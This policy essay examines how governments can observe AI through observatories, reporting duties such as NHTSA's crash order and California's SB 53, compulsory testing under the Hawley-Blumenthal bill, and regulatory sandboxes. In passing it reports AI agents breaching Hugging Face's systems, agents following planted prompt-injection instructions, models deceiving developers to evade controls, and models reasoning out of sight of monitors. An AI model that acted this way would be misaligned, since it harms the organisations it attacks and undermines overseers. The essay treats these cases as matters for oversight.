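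In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Because the agents were still under evaluation, an agency that tested products as a customer would probably not have known about them. The case therefore supports Whittlestone and Clark's account of the problem better than it supports their proposed solution.

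The second prediction was half right. Companies did become more secretive. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4, and Stein and Dunlop report that AI companies declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies. Hurried laws are harder to find. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act when Whittlestone and Clark were writing, yet its duties for hiring tools apply only from December 2027. California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

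The evidence for the third prediction is weakest. Outsiders did fill the gap, but many of those in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey were universities and non-profit groups. Stanford University publishes the AI Index, an annual statistical report, and the research group Epoch keeps a database of more than 500 notable models. Venture capitalists write the *State of AI Report*, and the institute warns that their perspective may influence it. More generally, these trackers depend on what companies disclose. When a developer publishes nothing about a model's computing power, Epoch has to estimate it, and Epoch can miss unreleased models.

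### From one audit to a routine test

The history of face-analysis tests shows what a rule-maker gains each time someone repeats or extends a measurement. It begins with *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing sets of test photographs. They assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. They then had three commercial products classify every face as male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

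The older test sets could easily hide such a failure. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one set, so an error rate of 34.7% in that group would have added 1.5 percentage points to the overall error. When researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, all three companies had narrowed the gap. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

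The audit tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Police and border officers want to know whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task that the audit did not test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that many people cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

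Grother and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border files. They counted false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, separately from false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

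False negatives and false positives harm different people. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, but a false positive in a search for passport fraud could lead to a false accusation or even deportation. Lawmakers who knew only that a product was "biased" could not tell which kind of error was involved.

The test was also large enough to show differences between products. On the high-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. A few very accurate database-search programs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. So a gap of this size is not inherent in the technology, and a government could reasonably require its own agencies to buy software without one. *Gender Shades* tested only three products, too few to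 support that conclusion.

Continuous testing would add a record over time, and part of such a record already exists. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm with its submission date and compares false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. A buyer can check whether a vendor's new version is fairer than the old one. But in June 2026 the table was still dated 5 March 2025. It also covers only algorithms that developers choose to submit, and those in the 2019 test were prototypes, not necessarily on sale. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to test commercial products, and to keep testing them because vendors update their systems frequently.

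Even perfect measurements would need careful interpretation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* points out that a false positive rate may be 100 times worse for one group than for another while the absolute difference in accuracy is below 1%. Whether that is serious depends on how the software is used. Suppose it wrongly matches 3 in every 10,000 pairs of different people from one group, and 3 in every million from another. At a border gate, where the software compares each traveller with one passport photograph, both rates are tiny. But if police compare a suspect's face with 10,000 photographs of other people from the suspect's own group, each search will produce an average of three false matches for the first group, and only one false match in every 33 searches for the second.

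### Who should collect the information

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 scheme for the UK covers more than product performance. It divides the information government might want into five kinds, which the table applies to the hiring tool.

| Kind of information | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The past applications and computing power that went into training it |
| Facts about data and model | Who made it, what it cost, and which larger model it relies on |
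| Processes | How the maker tested it for age bias, and who approved the release |
| Outputs and outcomes | How many applicants it scored, and how many errors came to light |
| Externalities | Loss of applicants' privacy, and recruiters who forget how to judge an application |

No single office could collect all this well. Central government can require companies to report standard facts in a common format, but a sector regulator better understands what those facts mean in its sector. The institute gives the example of medical diagnosis software. The UK's medicines regulator and care inspectorate already deal with the makers of diagnostic devices, so they are better placed than central government to judge how a new tool fits into the health service.

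Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products, complicate this division of labour. If every regulator monitored them separately, the developers would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a central body that deals directly with the developers and gathers reports from the sector regulators. For example, if a hiring tool and a lending tool both treated older people unfairly because they relied on the same model, the data protection regulator and the financial regulator would each see an isolated fault. The central body could trace both faults to the model, but only if both regulators reported what they found.

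The proposal for a Global AI Observatory extends the idea beyond one country. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, take as their model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which supplies governments with scientific assessments of the climate. They give the observatory six functions:

1. a worldwide database of AI incidents in a standard format
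2. a registry of the most important AI systems, chosen by how many people they affect, for how long and with what at stake
3. shared data on spending, locations and uses
4. working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as jobs, education, media and healthcare
5. options for regulation, including model laws
6. an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years

Mulgan and colleagues say the observatory should concentrate on facts and let governments decide what to do about them. Its fifth function, drafting model laws, fits awkwardly with this, because an organisation that drafts laws has an interest in finding evidence that they are needed. It would be safer for another organisation to do the drafting.

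Legitimacy is the other difficulty. In a longer essay on the plan, Mulgan and Siddarth admit that the UN has created many committees on digital technology, generally with little effect. The observatory would have to convince the United States, China, the EU and India, among others, as well as the largest companies. It would also have to work much faster than the IPCC.

These proposals would give a minister deciding what to do about hiring tools different kinds of evidence. Public Knowledge's authority could advise whether discrimination law already covers the tools. Whittlestone and Clark's agency could show which products treat older candidates worst and whether the products are improving. The Ada Lovelace Institute's scheme could help explain why, by connecting the results to a maker's testing or to a model that several products share. The global observatory could report what happened in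 countries where employers adopted the tools earlier. But the minister would still not know which remedy works, because none of these bodies would test one.

### Observatories that already exist

The early public observatories mostly tracked national policies and investment. When the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the European Commission's AI Watch in 2023, the observatory offered dashboards on AI strategies and investment across the EU, an annual index, and case studies on subjects such as face recognition and self-driving vehicles. The institute praised AI Watch's breadth and suitability for policymakers, but noted that it focused on Europe and that its dashboards did not use live data.

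The policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, covers a wider area. In 2023 it concentrated on strategies, skills and investment, and was developing a way to compare countries' supplies of computing power for AI. Such figures help a government see whether it is falling behind its neighbours, but would not help it decide whether a hiring tool needs regulating.

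Two newer bodies are closer to the IPCC. One is the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 with 40 experts from all regions. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, human rights, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

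At that rate, an annual report describes systems that have since improved by one to three doublings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has partly addressed this with shorter briefs on single subjects. It published the first, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026, soon after the event. The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of human control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Its most practical finding for rule-makers is that the problem is shifting from AI models to AI agents, whose failures could spread across organisations and borders. Rules that apply only to models could miss these failures.

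Expert panels can work faster than Whittlestone and Clark feared, at least after a conspicuous event. They are less suited to noticing slow changes that nobody has reported. The two panels are also not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between panels with separate leadership would be.

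### What benchmarks leave out

Much of the data a monitoring agency could collect cheaply is benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of how AI affects people. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives several reasons. A benchmark covers a limited set of tasks. Developers may have trained the system on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make a high score a poor guide to its performance on anything else. There are few standard tests for bias or for wider effects on society, so a government that relied on scores might spend its money on tools that do the public no good.

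Whittlestone and Clark concede that datasets and scores cannot capture the full range of effects, and that researchers must also study how AI systems interact with society. They see poor scores as a guide to where that research should begin. This is a fair defence of the face recognition tests, where measured differences gave people good reason to examine how police use the software. It is less convincing for harms that do not affect any score. If a hiring tool passed every test, an agency would have no reason to look at recruiters' declining attention to low-ranked applications.

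Better benchmarks would solve part of the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends measuring whether a system's performance carries over to new data and whether others can reproduce the results. Governments could also help design the tests and press companies to publish their scores routinely. These changes would make the scores more trustworthy, but the scores would still provide no findings about people.

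Stein and Dunlop propose collecting information after an AI system's release so that regulators know which firms build the model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Tests before release cannot provide this information because nobody can foresee every use. They point out that the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers to monitor the economy.

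In the hiring case, an agency would have to combine the employers' records with the software firm's records of who bought the tool and the developer's records of which software firms use its model. This raises privacy concerns, which Stein and Dunlop take seriously because a government that scanned people's conversations with chatbots would restrict political freedom. One option they mention is to monitor only businesses that use autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. Hiring would be fairly easy to include under such a limit, but the influence of chatbots on voters would be much harder to study because the evidence is in private conversations.

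Data on outcomes can also mislead if an agency has no figures from before the tool arrived. Suppose that employers with the tool shortlist 8% of older applicants, and employers without it shortlist 12%. If the first group shortlisted only 9% before they bought the tool, it probably accounts for only about one of the four percentage points between the groups. To make this correction, an agency has to start collecting data before anyone has shown that there is a problem.

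## Powers to obtain information: voluntary access, reporting duties and compulsory testing

Employers and developers hold most of the data an observation body needs, and they have little reason to share it before anyone has shown that there is a problem. How much the body learns therefore depends heavily on its legal powers. A body without legal powers can only buy what any customer can. Governments can also ask firms for voluntary access, require them to report certain facts, or compel them to submit their systems for testing.

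### What any customer can buy

Whittlestone and Clark chose customer access for their proposed agency, which allows more testing than it might seem to. An agency could buy a licence for the hiring tool, run it on pairs of invented applications and publish the results without the maker's approval. Where a developer lets anyone download a model, the agency can also run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and study it for as long as it likes.

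In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It tested agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, by planting malicious instructions where they would encounter them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. The results call for some caution because CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the test.

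Products that run on the developer's own computers are harder to study. The developer can change the model without telling customers, so a test from March may describe a system no longer in use by June. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) points out that some developers' terms of use forbid the kind of probing that safety tests require, and that a company can close the account of a researcher who breaks them. Customers also can't see a company's internal findings, so if the maker of the hiring tool had already discovered the age bias and kept quiet, they would have no way to know.

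### Voluntary access

Developers can voluntarily let officials examine a model before its public release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Digital Policy Alert records in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. A public model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, and testers can measure that ability only if the model doesn't refuse their requests.

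CAISI had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Its instructions come from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

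The UK's AI Security Institute is in the same position. The government set it up in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That summer, three leading developers had promised the government early access to their models. But Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release.

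Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published both reports after the models had been released. The British institute's work on trends may be more useful to rule-makers than reports on single models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Legislators would want to know this before drafting a rule that makes developers monitor their models' written reasoning.

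A company may refuse to give either institute anything, including its model, enough time to test it, or the results of the company's own tests. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument suggesting that this freedom need not matter much. Suppose four developers know that their models have risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and outsiders assume the average, 25, for any developer that doesn't publish its score. The two safest developers will publish to avoid being assumed riskier than they are. The average for the remaining two is now 35, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and everyone can work out the last score.

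The argument works only if outsiders know that there is something to disclose and treat silence as bad news. With AI, outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. They also cannot tell whether a silent company has a dangerous model or only fears a leak. Voluntary access therefore yields more information about companies that have less to hide.

In a 2023 post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed something stronger than customer access. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* outlined a voluntary pilot for the most capable or computing-intensive models. Developers would send the government a "training run report" before and during training, and before and after release. Ideally the government would have at least a month's notice of both training and release.

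The report would give the amount of computing power, the number and type of chips, and their location. It would also list every evaluation the developer had run, including tests for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access to the finished model could not replace the report, because officials might lack the skill to run some of the tests and because the report would arrive while the model was still in training. A team of one policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials.

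Three people could not check much of what developers told them, so the pilot would depend on honest reporting. The pilot could also discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a dangerous ability has nothing to report. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how government will use the information, possibly including protection from liability. Such protection would encourage companies to be open, but if it went too far, people harmed by a model could lose their claim against a company that had known of the danger.

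Mulani and Whittlestone also warn that compulsory or duplicate requests may reduce the amount and quality of information companies share. This is plausible for an engineer's candid opinion about a model, but less so for information about computing power, which developers must already plan and budget for.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to oversee themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

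The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

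As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of its five dated commitments requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government, so the accord may produce a good deal of evidence about AI systems that no observation body ever sees. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not signed the accord, so even the voluntary arrangements cover different companies.

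### Duties to report

A reporting duty requires a firm to disclose information but doesn't set a performance standard for its product. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has imposed one since June 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to companies that make or operate cars with automated driving systems, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. NHTSA could issue the order without new legislation because it already had statutory power to demand information about vehicle safety.

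The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash if the system had been running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash counted as serious if someone died or went to hospital, a car needed towing, an air bag deployed, or it involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with automated driving systems also had to report minor crashes every month. NHTSA has amended the order three times. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash, and makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow.

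The reports have helped NHTSA notice patterns in small accidents. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after reports that its cars had hit objects such as gates and chains. Nobody was hurt in these collisions, and each looked trivial by itself. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars.

NHTSA has also had to enforce its reporting rules, which would not exist under a voluntary scheme. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late.

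These gains mostly help enforcement. The order has been less useful for showing trends, because each amendment changes what companies count. For example, if reports about driver-assistance systems fell after June 2025, the new treatment of towed cars could explain part of the drop.

California has applied the same idea to AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

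- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

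This list is so narrow that it gives officials little warning of disasters. For example, nobody is known to have died or been injured when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only if the agents had also deceived it in the way the law describes. By comparison, NHTSA's order covers minor collisions, and these led to the Waymo recall.

SB 53 partly makes up for this by separately requiring the largest developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Customer access cannot provide this information. From 2027, a state department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

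Two public databases collect AI incidents without any legal power. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in news reports.

| Scheme | Who supplies the information | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Vehicle makers and operators | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | Individual reports, with some details removed |
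| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, often using news reports | No deadline | Individual cases with their sources |
| OECD monitor | News organisations, indirectly | No deadline | Individual cases and trends |

The public databases cover far more kinds of AI than either reporting duty, and researchers can check their sources. But the databases omit anything that journalists and volunteers don't notice. They are likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but unlikely to include a fault in a company's unreleased model.

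All four schemes are designed for events that somebody notices. A rejected applicant of 58 usually does not know that the hiring tool gave a younger person with the same record a higher score. The difference appears only when someone adds up thousands of results, so there is no incident to report.

For harms like this, a government can require regular statistics. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it would miss the age bias, and the law sets no score that a tool must reach. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. A rule-maker can learn little from a reporting duty like this, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.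 An employer that posted no audit may have broken the law, believed itself exempt, or not used such a tool at all.

### Counts and rates

Even complete reports can mislead if nobody knows how much people use the product. Suppose one company's cars have 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another's have 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first company has three times as many crashes but a lower rate, 3 per million miles compared with 10. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report the number of miles driven.

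NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months. Tesla had reported 273 of them and Honda 90. According to the Associated Press, about 830,000 Teslas had such a system at the time, compared with about 6 million Hondas. That is roughly 329 reported crashes per million Teslas and 15 per million Hondas.

This comparison is still unfair. Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data, while Honda relied largely on customer reports, so Honda probably missed many more crashes. The figures also don't show how far people drove with the systems switched on. A company that monitors its products closely can look worse than one that hardly monitors them, which is the same disincentive that Mulani and Whittlestone feared for AI developers.

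Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against its federal reports, but Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses which human drivers to compare against. That choice greatly affects the result because crash rates vary between cities and types of road.

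Even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring rare events. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have one death or none about one time in six, by chance. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo said this caused no collisions or injuries.

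This problem is harder for AI incident databases because AI use has no obvious unit equivalent to a mile. If incidents rise by half while AI use doubles, the rate falls by a quarter, but nobody publishes a figure for total AI use. Narrower denominators are easier to find. The maker of a hiring tool knows how many applications the tool has scored, and a reporting duty could include that number at almost no cost.

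### Compulsory testing: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Compulsory testing can find problems that firms have never looked for. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give federal officials the power to run the tests themselves. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for federal oversight of AI.

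The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill counts anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system as a developer. It might therefore cover a firm that built its hiring tool by heavily adapting one of the largest models, but it would not cover a firm that trained its own small model.

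The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. Officials would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a system to deceive its designers, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. The tests would have to be at least as demanding as the attacks officials expect in real use, and each developer would receive a report on the results.

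Developers could not release a covered system outside the company without meeting these duties. The minimum fine would be $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million for a full year. That is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so the ban on release would probably matter more to the largest developers than the minimum fine.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor computing hardware and cloud services continuously. The programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

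*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the bill but objects that it does not require companies to disclose anything before they begin training a system or use it internally. MIRI, an American organisation, regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone, so it is particularly concerned about systems that companies never release.

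The bill is less clear than this criticism suggests. A company can count as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, and officials may request information from any developer, whether or not it plans a release. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which may exclude a model still in training. It also doesn't require companies to tell officials that a system exists, so the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe remains.

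The bill sets no standard that a system must meet before release. A developer could take part, hand over everything officials requested, receive an alarming report and release the system the next day. The department would have to recommend rules to Congress but could not make them. The programme therefore passes the three tests for an observation body, despite its heavy penalties.

In practice, compulsory testing could become a form of approval. The bill does not define what it means to "participate" or set a deadline for officials to finish their tests. If the department decided that participation meant waiting for the results, it could delay a release for months without declaring the system unsafe. A time limit on testing would prevent this. Officials might also hesitate to let a company release a system they had just found dangerous, and Congress would probably face pressure to give them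 a veto.

Some senators already wanted a licensing power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would create a licensing power and override state AI laws, which could put SB 53's reports at risk.

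None of these proposals had become law by the autumn. S. 2938 went to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026. They cited recent attacks by AI agents on public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election.

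Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the broader talks had also stalled two weeks later. A Republican objection then blocked another AI safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so S. 2938 will have to be reintroduced unless it passes by early January 2027. Meanwhile, the White House accord leaves testing to the companies and the auditors they hire.

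### Trade secrets, independence and money

A developer's model weights may be its most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. The bill provides for classified testing but has no specific rules on how officials must protect what they receive. Examining weights on the developer's own computers where possible would be safer, because a department that held copies from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies.

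Companies may also argue that compulsory disclosure takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. A company could be entitled to compensation if the government broke a promise to keep its data confidential, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing how the government might use them. A law on AI testing should therefore state in advance who may see the material, what they may do with it and what they may publish.

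Secrecy has drawbacks for rule-makers too. NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold the written description of a crash and the version of the software involved, and Tesla has often done so. Outsiders can then count the crashes but cannot tell what went wrong or whether a newer version fixed it. Classified AI tests would inform some members of Congress, but independent researchers could not check the findings. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and the overall result but withhold details that would help an attacker.

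Independence is hardest to protect where the body depends on the goodwill of the firms it studies. If an institute publishes a harsh report, the firm may provide its next model late or not at all. The accord's auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies choose and pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly wrong. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies. AI developers could pay for testing through similar fees, as long as a public body chose the testers.

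Government funding avoids that conflict but has to be large enough. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million, while Congress allotted the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. S. 2938 authorises no money, so the Department of Energy would have to pay for the tests from its existing budget. The department has supercomputers and long experience with classified work, but it might not have the staff to run the tests, and every developer would have to wait for them.

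## Regulatory sandboxes: how they work and which rules stay in force

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm voluntarily brings its product to the regulator because it expects a benefit, such as advice on what the law requires, a faster route to market or temporary relief from a rule. Compulsory testing, by contrast, obliges a developer to hand over its system.

### The UK's financial sandbox

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, traces regulatory sandboxes to British financial regulation in 2016. A start-up with a new payment app could not then serve any customers without authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's financial firms. Authorisation was slow and costly for a firm that did not yet know whether anybody wanted its product.

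The FCA opened its sandbox in June 2016 and admitted firms in groups. An applicant had to show that its idea was new and would probably benefit consumers, and that the firm needed the sandbox and was ready to start. The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 applicants for the first group, and 18 of those were ready to begin testing that autumn. Each firm ran a short trial with a limited number of real customers, under safeguards agreed with the FCA, such as a promise to compensate anyone who lost money.

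The FCA could authorise a firm for the trial only, explain how it would apply a rule to the firm, waive or modify one of its own rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. It could not set aside Acts of Parliament or EU law, which then applied in the UK. Any regulator has this limit: it can relax only the rules it has power over. This matters for AI because a hiring tool may have to comply with discrimination, data protection and AI laws, which different authorities usually enforce.

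### From application to exit report

AI sandboxes follow much the same steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules for EU sandboxes, sets them out.

The firm first sends in a form describing itself and its project. A system already on the market qualifies only if the firm is about to modify it substantially. The maker of the hiring tool would therefore have to enter a new version, even though the version employers already use is the one marking down older candidates.

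Officials then choose among the applicants and must answer within three months. They consider at least five criteria: whether the firm faces a difficulty that calls for a sandbox, how much regulators could learn, how the project would serve the public interest, how mature and economically viable it is, and how innovative the system is. The draft does not weight these criteria, so an authority could fill its sandbox with commercially promising products from which it learns very little.

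Next, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that lists the objectives, the legal requirements they will examine and an end date. Under the hiring tool's plan, they might examine the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, compare the scores of older and younger candidates, and finish within six months. Where the risks make them necessary, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

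During the trial, the authority keeps records and can ask the firm for more information. It can suspend or end the trial if the firm breaks the plan, or if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm and the authority can agree to extend the trial.

Within two months of the end of the firm's time in the sandbox, the authority gives it an exit report describing the legal questions that came up, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents and the lessons for similar cases. The firm can also ask for written proof of what it did. Neither document is a licence, and the firm must still show that its product complies with the law. An employer who reads in a sales brochure that a hiring tool "completed the national AI sandbox" could easily mistake this for official approval.

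### Arrangements that resemble a sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" loosely. The usual German term, *Reallabor* (real-world laboratory), also covers institutions that only promote innovation and have no regulatory function, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks. The table compares sandboxes with four arrangements that people may confuse with them.

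| Arrangement | What it would offer the maker of a hiring tool | Does a regulator supervise a trial? | Do the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Guidance during a trial, and sometimes relief from rules | Yes | Sometimes, for participants |
| Testbed | Equipment, data and technical help | No | No |
| Advice office | Answers to questions about the law | No | No |
| Pilot law | The same temporary rule as for everyone else it covers | Not necessarily | Yes, for everyone it covers |
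| Simple waiver | Permission to ignore a particular rule | No | Yes, for one firm |

A pilot law might, for two years, require every employer in one city to test its hiring tools for age bias. The law would give lawmakers evidence about employers that would never volunteer for a trial. German law also has experimentation clauses, which let officials suspend a legal requirement so that somebody can test a new product or procedure. Such a clause may provide the legal basis for a sandbox, but if nobody supervises the test and records the results, it only waives the requirement.

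Sandboxes are hard to distinguish from advice offices, because much of what firms want from a sandbox is advice. The Bundesnetzagentur would admit only firms with a legal question that a lawyer could not easily answer and that matters to other firms too. This rule is sensible for a regulator that wants to learn, since it would learn little from questions whose answers are already known.

### Guidance or suspended rules

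Some sandboxes leave every rule in force and help firms comply, while others suspend rules for the firms taking part. The FCA's did some of both. The SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced by Republican U.S. Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025, would suspend rules for participating firms.

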